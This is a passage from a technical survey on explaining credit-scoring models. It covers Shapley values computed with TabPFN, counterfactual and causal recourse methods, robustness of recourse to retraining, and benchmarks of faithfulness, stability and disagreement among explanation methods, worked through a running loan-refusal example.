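Models such as *TabPFN-3* can use the fact that a cell is empty in their predictions, so emptying a cell may not be a neutral way to leave a feature out. If people who leave the employer field blank default more often, blanking that field gives the score of someone who withheld the information. When the applicant did leave it blank, filling in a typical employer before computing the explanation would hide a reason for the score. It is safer to treat "blank" as its own value, which can appear in both the applicant's row and the reference data.

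### Rerunning the model without the column

Deleting a column avoids both artificial values and misleading blanks. For a foundation model, the value function of Rundel and colleagues is

v(S) = q(approve | x_S, D_S),

where D_S is the lender's table with only the columns in S.

Column deletion was compared with marginal averaging on three datasets with six numerical features each, using 256 labelled rows and 25 repeats of each run. For the same amount of computation, column deletion almost always gave a smaller error. However, the error was measured against the exact values from column deletion, and marginal averaging estimates a different quantity.

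The cost depends on how many people need explanations. With n labelled rows, m people to explain, M subsets and L reference rows, the cost of the attention calculations is proportional to

- (n² + nm) × M for deleting columns
- n² + nmML for marginal averaging.

Deleting columns and retraining the model takes less computation than filling in the left-out features from reference rows when there are about as many reference rows as labelled rows. But with 1,000 labelled rows, 100 feature subsets and 100 reference rows, deleting columns takes about nine times as much computation to explain the decision for one applicant.

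Retraining without the credit history column also makes the network rely more on whatever correlates with credit history, so v(S) describes a new predictor instead of the one that refused the loan. If the original model's outputs equal the true probabilities, deleting columns gives the same result as conditional averaging. A feature the original model doesn't use can therefore receive a nonzero attribution, as it can under conditional averaging.

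### Conditional Shapley values with TabPFN

Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN to explain other models. Their method relies on the fact that the conditional average is the best prediction of f(x) from the known features alone, so any good regression model can estimate it. For each subset S, the procedure is:

1. Score a set of real past cases with the model to be explained.
2. Give TabPFN a table with only the columns in S and those scores as the labels.
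3. Ask TabPFN to predict the score of the new case from its values in S.

The model being explained scores only real rows, so its behaviour on impossible rows does not matter. Other regression methods can also work with only real rows, but with ten features they would have to be trained 1,022 times. TabPFN avoids this repeated training.

The study compared TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5 with many existing methods. In simulations with eight normally distributed features, TabPFN was the best of the regression methods. Methods that assume a normal or similar distribution were more accurate, but that assumption held in these simulations.

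The true values are unknown for real data, so the team measured the average squared difference between the model's output and the estimate of v(S). A lower number is better, but it cannot reach zero when the missing features matter. The table gives the best result for each approach.

| Dataset | Features | Marginal averaging | Best existing method | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (shellfish) | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
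| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult income | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

On the abalone data, TabPFN took about four minutes, while the best existing method, a generative neural network, took almost 12 hours. Some of the difference is due to hardware, since TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods ran on ordinary processors. On the diabetes data, plain linear regression came within 0.001 of TabPFN and took two seconds.

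On the wine data, TabPFN's error was nearly twice that of the best method, although Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse when it is not the best method. The model being explained was a random forest, whose output jumps from one value to another, and separate random forests estimated its conditional averages best. These separate forests took over nine hours, while TabPFN took about half an hour.

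The team also tried leaving the columns in place and marking the unknown features as missing, which avoids giving TabPFN a new table for each subset. With one version of TabPFN, this raised the error on the abalone data from 1.14 to 5.80. They suspect that TabPFN's synthetic training tables included too few entirely empty columns.

None of the models explained on real data was a deep network. TabPFN did best on models with smooth outputs, so it may suit neural networks better than random forests, but a lender would have to test this. The number of subsets also makes the explanations slow to compute. With 14 features there are over 16,000 subsets, and explaining 162 people from the income data took about three days, or 11 hours with a faster setting that was about as accurate. For a larger credit file, a lender would have to sample the subsets.

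## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the outcome

A refused applicant may care more about what would have led to an approval than about how much each of three features contributed to the gap in scores. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed version of the applicant's row that the model would approve, for example: "With a debt ratio of 20% and no late payments, we would have approved your loan." Anyone with access to the model can check this with one query. The explanation also doesn't require defining what it means to leave out a feature, because every feature in the changed row has a value.

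### The nearest row with the other decision

Many changed rows would get an approval, including that of a millionaire, so the useful ones are close to the applicant's own. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the row x′ that minimises

λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the target score and d is a distance. The number λ sets how much missing the target counts, and the search raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The suggested distance is

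d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ.

MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of column j, which measures how far a typical value lies from the column's median. Dividing by it puts euros and years on a common scale. Summing absolute differences also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which are easier to communicate.

The squared term penalises scores above and below the target equally, so the formula can select a row that doesn't change the decision. In the loan example, suppose the target is 0.50 and only the eight rows in the table are available. A row with one problem removed can score 0.45, and a row with two removed can score 0.55. Both miss the target by 0.05, but the first is closer to the applicant, so the formula selects it even though the lender would still refuse the loan. A slightly higher target, such as 0.60, solves this. Many later methods instead minimise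 the distance subject to the condition f(x′) ≥ t. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) reports that the 2017 method changed the model's decision in 84.6% of cases, while all the other methods it compared did so every time.

### Searching with queries alone

Wachter and colleagues used gradients to find x′. With queries alone, the search has to work by trial and error. Schleich and Zhang (2021), in *GeCo*, use a genetic algorithm, as LORE does:

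1. Copy the applicant's row many times and change a feature or two in each copy, using values that occur in a database of past cases.
2. Query the model on every copy and keep the most promising ones.
3. Create new candidates by changing these further and by combining the changes from two of them.
4. Repeat until the best few candidates all get the desired decision and a new round no longer improves on them.

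In the loan example, the first round might try each change alone and get scores of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.45. Combining the two best changes, a lower debt ratio and no late payments, raises the score to 0.70, which is enough for approval. The search starts with few changes because people can rarely act on a list of ten. A simpler method, growing spheres, samples rows at increasing distances from the applicant until one gets the other decision.

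*On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) points out that none of these searches is certain to find the nearest counterfactual. A more distant one is still true of the model, but an applicant who follows it may do more than necessary.

### Any two of the three problems

No single change is enough for the refused applicant, but any two are:

| Problems removed | Problem that remains | New score |
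|---|---|---|
| High debt ratio and late payments | Low income | 0.70 |
| Low income and late payments | High debt ratio | 0.65 |
| Low income and high debt ratio | Late payments | 0.55 |

These are the same three pairs that the anchor search found sufficient for a refusal. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved a general connection between the two kinds of explanation. Here, it means that a successful change has to remove at least one problem from every pair that guarantees a refusal. Removing only late payments leaves low income and high debt, which still guarantee a refusal, but removing any two problems breaks all three pairs.

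The two lists are identical here only because the example is symmetric. If late payments alone guaranteed a refusal, and low income and high debt together also did, an applicant with all three problems would have to remove the late payments and one of the other two to avoid refusal. The theorem applies to rules without exceptions, but an anchor may allow exceptions in 5% of cases, so the connection is only approximate for real anchors.

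Late payments have the largest Shapley attribution (−0.217), but each feature appears in two of the three counterfactuals, so none is more necessary than the others. The applicant can get the loan without changing the late payments, by fixing the two features with the smallest attributions.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found a more serious mismatch in a boosted-tree model of credit risk. For one refused person, each of the four features with the largest SHAP values either could not be changed or could not produce an approval on its own. Changing either monthly income or the number of credit lines could produce one. Cheon and colleagues therefore score each feature by the share of feasible changes to it that lead to an approval. In the loan example, every feature would score zero. That can mean that nothing the applicant does will help or that only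 joint changes will, and an applicant would need to know which.

### Distances, constraints and plausible rows

The nearest counterfactual depends on how the analyst measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With a plain squared distance, which ignores the columns' different scales, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. It also returned race codes such as 0.3 and −0.4 until the team restricted the column to its two valid values. With the MAD-weighted distance, the counterfactuals changed only the exam scores and, for Black students, race. A change of race is useless as advice, but it showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

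The median absolute deviation (MAD) cannot be calculated for categorical features. GeCo counts a changed category as 1 and divides a numerical change by the column's range, so that every change lies between 0 and 1. It then takes a weighted average of three quantities: the share of features that change, the average change and the largest change. None of these measures the effort a change would take, so getting a university degree and changing the purpose of a loan each count as one changed category.

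Some changes are impossible, so someone also has to write constraints for the search. Schleich and Zhang let an analyst specify that gender stays the same, that age can only increase, and that a higher level of education adds at least four years to a person's age. In the examples from Cheon and colleagues, a longer account history also makes the person older, and a savings balance has to be zero if there is no savings account.

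Constraints can rule out most of the options. An applicant can't erase a record of late payments and may have to wait years for it to drop off the file. Of the three routes to an approval, the only one available sooner is to raise income and lower the debt ratio. That route doesn't involve the feature with the largest attribution.

The changed row should also describe someone who could exist. Deep networks can respond sharply to tiny, unnatural changes in their inputs, called adversarial perturbations. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that researchers find these perturbations in essentially the same way, by searching for the nearest row with a different decision. GeCo makes unrealistic rows less likely by letting the analyst group related columns, such as education and income, and then using only combinations of their values found in the database. The row as a whole can still be unusual,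 because GeCo doesn't restrict combinations across groups unless the analyst adds a rule.

### Offering several counterfactuals

Since a lender rarely knows which changes an applicant would find easiest, it can offer a choice. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together by minimising

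(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ)) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The loss is zero once a score is safely past the threshold, so DiCE avoids the problem with the squared term. The second part keeps the counterfactuals close to the applicant's row. The third part rewards variety among them, measured by the determinant of a matrix K with entries Kᵢⱼ = 1 / [1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)].

For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them, so it is 0 when they are identical. In the loan example, any two counterfactuals differ in two features. If distance is the number of differing features, the determinant for each pair is 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89. A large λ₂ can produce varied suggestions that are too far from the applicant to be useful, so the analyst has to balance the two weights.

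The original version of DiCE uses gradients. According to *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), DiCE can also search for counterfactuals at random or with a genetic algorithm, so it can work using only queries to the model.

### Recourse through a causal model

Recourse is a change that a person can make to get a different decision. A counterfactual gives the feature values an applicant needs, but not how to reach them. In real life, changing one feature often changes others.

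In the version of the loan example with amounts in euros, if the applicant's monthly income rises from €2,000 to €4,000 and debt payments stay at €900, the debt ratio falls from 45% to 22.5%. If the model treats this ratio like the reference applicant's 20%, the score rises to 0.55. The counterfactual lists income and debt ratio as two changes, but the rise in income achieves both.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search for the action that takes the least effort, rather than for the nearest row. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on others. The procedure infers the person's circumstances from the current row, applies the action, and uses the equations to update every feature that depends on those the action changed.

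"Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" gives the example of a lender that approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. A counterfactual that changes only salary requires a raise of $25,000. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough for approval ($85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000).

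For 50 people whom a model had classified as risky in a German credit dataset, standard counterfactual methods recommended actions that took more effort than those chosen with a causal model. The difference averaged 39% when the classifier was logistic regression and 65% when it was a decision tree. However, the researchers fitted the causal equations by regression on a graph they had drawn up, and they used the same equations to predict what each action would achieve. If the graph is wrong, an action may not have the predicted effect. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately avoided causal models because they are hard to build and explain.

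### When the model changes before the applicant returns

Raising one's income can take a year, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. Nearest counterfactuals are particularly vulnerable to retraining because they lie just past the decision boundary, so even a small shift in the boundary can reverse the predicted approval.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often this happens with neural networks. They trained five small MLPs on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals, and tested them on 200 changed versions of each network. The changes included retraining on resampled data, adding new data and using a different architecture. For two of the datasets, the table shows how many counterfactuals still worked and how far they were from the original row.

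| Method | Home-equity credit: still valid | Distance | Breast cancer: still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.435 | 67.8% | 1.157 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 | 58.5% | 0.689 |
| Nearest favourable training case | 83.1% | 0.858 | 94.8% | 1.554 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 | 97.0% | 1.860 |
| RobX (balanced) | 100.0% | 0.959 | 99.9% | 1.917 |

On the credit data, nearly half the standard counterfactuals stopped working after the model changed, although none of the eight kinds of change altered more than 5% of ordinary predictions on average. A lender that checked only how many decisions its new model changed would badly underestimate how many of its earlier recommendations had failed.

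RobX only needs to query the model. It tests the current model on 1,000 slightly altered copies of each counterfactual, and if their scores are too low or vary too much, it moves the counterfactual towards a past case with stable, favourable predictions. On the credit data, this more than doubled the distance between the applicant and the counterfactual, so the applicant would have to make larger changes. APΔS did well on the credit data without the extra distance, but it failed on the breast cancer data and requires access to the network's weights. The benchmark used only numerical features and did not account for whether people could make the changes.

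In the loan example, the scores roughly indicate how safe each route is. If retraining lowers every score by 0.06, the applicant who changed income and debt falls from 0.55 to 0.49 and is refused again. The other two routes still lead to approval.

Making recourse more robust can disadvantage some groups more than others. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) tested three robust methods on 39 datasets with logistic regression and small neural networks. The methods steered people towards parts of the data where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones, and these parts mostly reflect the majority's behaviour. This steering left people with fewer options and widened disparities between groups.

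Ganesh and colleagues argue that the institution should share responsibility for keeping its recommendations valid. Retraining usually produces many models that are about equally accurate, and a lender can choose one under which more of its earlier recommendations still work, so applicants need less of a safety margin.

### Raising the score without lowering the risk

Recourse can also fail because many people follow it. Suppose many applicants lower their recorded debt ratio by borrowing from relatives, which doesn't appear in a credit file. Their scores rise, but they are no more likely to repay. Once the lender sees how these loans turn out and retrains the model, the model will give less weight to the debt ratio, and the lender may refuse the next applicants who follow the same advice. Researchers call changes like these gaming, as opposed to improvement, which changes the outcome the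 model is meant to predict.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compared standard counterfactuals and causal recourse, which both aim at a favourable prediction, with improvement-focused recourse, which finds the cheapest action a for which

P(the person is qualified after a | x, a) ≥ t_r,

where t_r is the required probability of success. In lending, "qualified" means that the person would repay the loan.

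The team simulated people following each kind of advice, then refitted the model on data that included them. In a college-admission example based on real data, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% among those who had followed standard counterfactuals or causal recourse, but did not fall among those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The experiment made gaming the model easier than improving. The size of the drop shows what can happen under that condition, but it does not predict how many loan applicants would be affected.

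Changing a real cause does not always help either. In another example from König and colleagues, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, and the model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. Rejected applicants are told to get a degree, but only 18% of those who get one become qualified. If these new graduates make up a fifth of the new training data, only about 43% of all degree holders are qualified, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

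A lender can't distinguish gaming from improvement by querying the model, because both raise f(x) but only improvement makes repayment more likely. It needs causal knowledge to give advice that reduces risk, and it often lacks that knowledge. It could instead promise to honour its recommendations for a fixed period, even if a new model would reject the applicants who followed them. That would protect applicants who act in good faith, but if the advice only raised their scores, the lender would be approving loans that they are no more likely to repay.

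## Faithfulness, stability and disagreement between methods

A single query to the model can confirm a counterfactual, but not a feature attribution such as the claim that late payments contributed −0.217 to the refused applicant's score. Researchers have devised tests for attributions, but many of these tests favour particular methods, and the methods often produce different attributions for the same prediction.

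### Three separate qualities

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. It is stable if repeated runs on the same case, or runs on nearly identical cases, produce nearly the same explanation. It is plausible if people find it convincing.

A loan officer who writes sensible-sounding reasons from memory, without querying the model, gives explanations that are plausible but neither faithful nor stable. Software that lists the features in alphabetical order for every applicant gives explanations that are only stable. The anchor search can be faithful without being stable, because it finds three equally good rules for the refused applicant, and software that breaks the tie at random could report a different true rule on each run.

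Faithful explanations can also look wrong. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) quotes a data scientist who had seen two explanations of the same loan denial. The first showed a bankruptcy contributing to the denial, while the second showed it favouring approval. The data scientist would trust the prediction only with the first explanation. But if the model had learned to favour applicants with a bankruptcy, the second explanation would be the faithful one.

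*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so we can judge it only if the explanation makes a definite claim. "Late payments: −0.217" makes a definite claim when the reader knows that the number is a Shapley value for the score, relative to an applicant with none of the three problems.

Some researchers define faithfulness differently. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it matches the true relationships in the data. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula and trained several models on them. In the formula, the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than delinquencies (25 against 24). The SHAP values for a convolutional neural network reversed that order (22.6 against 25.4). This explanation is wrong by Li's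 definition, but it may describe the network perfectly, which is what matters for a refused applicant.

### What the common tests miss

The simplest test of a surrogate such as LIME's is fit, meaning how closely its scores agree with the model's on rows near the case. The equal-weight surrogate for the refused loan fits closely but still gets one decision wrong. As with ABLE and LIME, a comparison of two surrogates is fair only if both are tested on the same rows.

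A surrogate can fit a model's predictions perfectly and still be wrong about which features the model uses. In the earlier example, age and credit history always went together, so a surrogate that used only age would match a model that used only credit history on every real applicant.

Removal tests work on any ranking of features:

1. Rank the features by the size of their attributions.
2. Replace the top feature with its reference value and query the model.
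3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue down the list.
4. Check whether the score moves towards the reference score faster than it does with the features in random order.

With the Shapley ranking, the refused applicant's score goes from 0.30 to 0.45, then 0.70, then 0.80. If debt comes first instead of late payments, the scores are the same, so the test can't show which ranking is better. The altered rows may also be unrealistic, in which case a large change in score may only show how the network responds to strange inputs.

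A variant called ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids the strange rows. It deletes the top-ranked columns from the whole table, trains a new model, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting random columns. But this tests a new model instead of the one that made the decision, and it evaluates a ranking for the whole table instead of for one applicant. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) applied ROAR to five methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP for neural networks, on income and credit-card default data. The methods scored similarly, and none was consistently best.

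To test stability, the analyst explains one case several times, or explains copies of it with a little noise added, and records the average and largest changes in the explanation. An explanation that always lists the features alphabetically passes this test. A faithful explanation can fail it if the model's behaviour changes sharply between copies.

One way to test whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it does not depend on what the model has learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this check necessary but not sufficient. The survey lists published results of the check for many methods that use a network's internals, but none for LIME or KernelSHAP.

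### Four methods on models with known reasons

A more direct test is to explain a model that people can read, and compare the explanation with the model. One team did this for LIME, SHAP, LINDA-BN and ACV on 14 tabular datasets. LINDA-BN fits a network of probabilistic dependencies to rows near the case. ACV trains a random forest to imitate the original model, then uses the forest to look for a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same with high probability.

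The 35 models were decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. For a tree, the team counted a feature as relevant if it lay on the path that the case followed. For a regression, it counted the features with the largest coefficients. The team averaged five explanations of each case and measured:

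- precision, the share of the explanation's top features that were relevant
- recall, the share of the relevant features that were among the explanation's top features
- the correlation between the explanation's ranking of all features and the true ranking.

LIME and SHAP generally had high precision but lower recall, meaning that the features they ranked highest usually mattered, but they missed others that also did. All four methods ranked the full list of features poorly. LINDA-BN found most of the relevant features, but mainly because it selected so many. ACV's random forest reproduced the original models' predictions well, but its explanations were often poor, which confirms that a good fit does not guarantee correct explanations.

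No method was best for every type of model. SHAP had excellent precision on decision trees but did badly on regressions. LIME did better than SHAP on regressions, where its linear surrogate has the same form as the model, but it did badly on naive Bayes, where feature effects are not linear.

SHAP's poor result is partly due to how the team measured faithfulness. They ranked a regression's features by their coefficients, which are the same for everyone, while Shapley values also depend on the person. Someone with an average income should get a Shapley value of zero for income, however large the coefficient is. The team recognised this mismatch. They also chose their cut-off for "top features" because it gave the most faithful results, so the precision and recall figures may be somewhat inflated.

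None of the 35 models was a neural network, and the team warns that a method that works on simple models may not work on complex ones. Nobody can read the true reasons for a prediction directly from a deep network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a partial solution for text, which is to plant a shortcut in the data. On a loan table, an analyst could add a column that predicts the outcome almost perfectly, train the network, confirm with queries that its scores follow that column, and check whether each explanation method ranks the column first. This would test whether a method finds one dominant reason, but not whether it divides credit correctly among several.

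### The 32-dataset benchmark

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 classification datasets from TabArena. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the output changes. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each dataset, then explained up to five cases per class that all three models got right and up to five that all three got wrong.

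The team measured faithfulness by how well each feature's attribution matched the change in output after replacing that feature, on a scale from −1 to 1. They measured stability by adding a little noise to the row and checking how much the explanation changed. The table shows the range of average results for correctly predicted cases across ten bands of model accuracy.

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under noise (lower is better) |
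|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

The test does almost the same thing as feature ablation, and Pereira and colleagues themselves suggest that this inflates the method's much higher faithfulness score. In the loan example, ablation reports exactly the single-replacement effects that the test measures, so its correlation with them is 1. The exact Shapley values contain no error, but their correlation is only 0.87. In a second test, which removed features cumulatively, the three methods' averages differed by at most about 0.04 in these cases.

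LIME was fairly stable but hardly faithful, which the team attributes to LIME's settings, including a narrow kernel. KernelSHAP used only 200 samples per explanation, on tables with as many as 1,776 features, so some of its instability is probably sampling noise that more samples would reduce. The averages also don't show some extreme cases. In one accuracy band, the worst change for feature ablation was 72.6, while a typical change was well under 1.

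Pereira and colleagues conclude that the quality of explanations depends mainly on the dataset, and not on the model's accuracy. The claim about accuracy has better support, because more accurate models did not consistently get better explanations. The strongest evidence for the dataset's influence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and how widely an explanation spreads credit among them. But some correlation is expected, because the maximum of that measure rises with the number of features. The number of features was only weakly to moderately related to faithfulness and stability. The benchmark also did not include deep networks.

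Faithfulness metrics can also disagree with each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines this for tabular classifiers, where users have so many metrics to choose from that they are unsure which to trust. A developer who reports only one metric may have picked the one that favors the explanation method.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues tested deep networks and also interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered methods to disagree when they picked different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them opposite signs. They did not mind if only the numbers differed, since LIME weights and Shapley values are on different scales.

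The team turned these answers into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

|top_k(E₁) ∩ top_k(E₂)| / k.

Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. Equal-weight LIME and Shapley values agree completely on all of these measures in the loan example, because they rank the three problems in the same order.

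The researchers trained a network with four hidden layers, a logistic regression and two tree-based models on two tabular datasets. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, and the other described 1,000 German loan applicants with 20. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For the network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in broadly opposite orders. The methods disagreed at least as much for the network as for logistic regression, and more on the credit data than on the defendant data.

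Too few samples can't be the main cause of the disagreement, because the team raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing and calculated the Shapley values exactly for the seven-feature dataset. However, LIME and KernelSHAP are the only one of the 15 pairs in which both methods are model-agnostic, so the study gives limited evidence about disagreement among such methods.

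The gradient methods split into two groups. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a row. Gradients multiplied by the feature's value agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference row to the row being explained. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly, even on logistic regression. The split suggests a harmless cause, which is that the groups measure different things. The first group measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the second group measures how much the feature's actual value contributed, so their results need not match.

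### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the network's predictions about defendants. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it had appeared. Another third were about one explanation matching their intuition better, and 23% were about LIME and SHAP being the usual choice for tabular data.

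Choosing between explanations by intuition favors the most plausible one. If a network relies on race, the faithful explanation may look wrong, and a reviewer who rejects it loses evidence of the problem.

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between methods in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two would measure faithfulness. The study's widely noted finding that 86% of responses showed arbitrary choices or no method at all therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

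### When different answers are all correct

The loan example gives three sets of numbers for the same refusal. The last two columns give each set's root-mean-square error in predicting how the score changes when the analyst replaces some of the applicant's values. The first of these columns covers replacements of a single value, and the second covers all seven possible replacements.

| Explanation | Income | Debt | Late payments | Error, single replacements | Error, all replacements |
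|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow LIME | −0.100 | −0.150 | −0.150 | 0 | 0.065 |
| Equal-weight LIME | −0.125 | −0.175 | −0.225 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| Shapley values | −0.117 | −0.167 | −0.217 | 0.041 | 0.031 |

Narrow LIME is perfect for single replacements but worst overall, and Shapley values do best overall. Both methods are correct, but they suit different questions. Narrow LIME's figure of 0.15 is what an applicant needs to see the effect of having no late payments, while the Shapley values explain how the lender's score came to be 0.50 below the reference.

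*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the score instead of the decision, and use the same features.
2. Compare their reference data and how they leave features out.
3. Measure each method's sampling error against a run with many more queries.
4. Treat what remains as a real disagreement only if everything else matches.

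Even a legitimate choice between explanations can be abused. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared about 92,000 explanations and found very high disagreement between methods. Someone choosing among several counterfactuals could include or leave out particular features. In the loan example, a lender that did not want to discuss its late-payment records could truthfully offer only the counterfactual that changes income and debt. Choosing the method before seeing any results would limit this.

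Two explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, since they can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains neural networks to make different explanation methods agree more. The resulting networks may be easier to explain, but the explanations would still need to be tested against them.

### Sampling noise and differences between models

More queries reduce sampling noise, but they don't remove disagreement between methods that measure different things. Suppose software estimates Shapley values by averaging over randomly chosen orders of the three problems. With three orders, late payments are not the sole top reason in about 20% of runs. With ten orders, that falls to 4%. But no number of queries will make narrow LIME rank late payments above debt, because each has the same effect on its own.

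Noise can also come from the choice of artificial rows. Piaggesi and colleagues describe this as a main source of instability in local surrogates such as LIME. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but not any bias from the way the software generates the rows.

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three features differed. A fairness audit might find sex among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for an XGBoost model that makes the same prediction. Both explanations could be faithful, so an auditor has to explain the model the institution used.

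### What to report with an explanation

The survey's ten-item checklist covers the model and output, the features and how the analyst grouped them, the reference data, the rule for leaving features out, the sampling settings, test results and known weaknesses. Its example record, for a credit model with 14 columns, includes 1,000 reference rows and a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

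For the refused applicant, it would be enough to record that the numbers are Shapley values for the score, that the reference is one applicant with none of the three problems, and that the calculation used all eight rows and so has no sampling error. The record should also include a warning that the problems interact, so a problem's attribution does not predict the effect of removing it.

With a larger table, the lender would have to sample, and should then also record the number of queries, the random seed and the spread of each attribution over repeated runs. If the lowest-ranked reason shown to the applicant often swaps places with the next one between runs, the lender should run more queries or treat the two as tied.

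## How much one explanation can reveal about a complex model

An explanation can be accurate, stable and well documented but still reveal little about any row except the one it describes. This matters when people use explanations to plan. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She decides to earn $5,000 more a year and save it. By the time she reaches $14,000, she will be 34 and earning $55,000, but the counterfactual only guarantees approval for someone who is 32 and earns $50,000. Her plan relies on the model treating similar rows similarly, and she can't tell from the explanation whether it does.

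### Which models remain possible

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, worked out a general way to test how much an explanation reveals. They later retitled the paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

Let F be the set of functions that the recipient thinks the model could be. Once the recipient knows the applicant's score, only the functions that give this score remain:

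F_predict = {g in F : g(x) = f(x)}.

An explanation narrows the set to functions that would also have led to the same explanation:

F_explain = {g in F_predict : g and f have the same explanation at x}.

An explanation can easily rule out a few functions, but the remaining set may still include functions with almost any behavior. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the remaining set, F_explain, is less complex than the original set, F_predict.

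They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can match random noise. Draw n random rows and flip a coin for each one to label it +1 or −1. Then choose the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The average match over many repetitions is the Rademacher complexity,

Rₙ(F) = E [ max (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the label of row xᵢ and the maximum is over all g in F. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, and a set with only one function has a complexity of 0.

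In the loan example, suppose the eight rows are equally likely, an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as −1, any combination of decisions is possible, and n = 1. If the recipient knows only that the lender refused this applicant, some remaining rule can match either label on any of the other seven rows, so the complexity is 7/8 = 0.875. A counterfactual reveals the decision for one more row and lowers the complexity to 0.75, so it is informative. An explanation that only repeats the refusal is perfectly faithful but leaves the complexity at 0.875.

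### One slope, many possible curves

Continuous columns change the result because a random row almost never exactly matches the row in the explanation. Suppose a model's score depends only on income. At €2,000 a month the score is 0.30, and the gradient is 0.10 per €1,000.

On a graph of score against income, this explanation fixes one point on the curve and the slope there. A few cents to either side, the curve can go almost anywhere. For any random set of other incomes, the fixed stretch can be short enough to miss them all, so the functions with this gradient can fit labels assigned by coin flips as well as the whole of F_predict can. The gradient rules out many functions without making the remaining set less complex.

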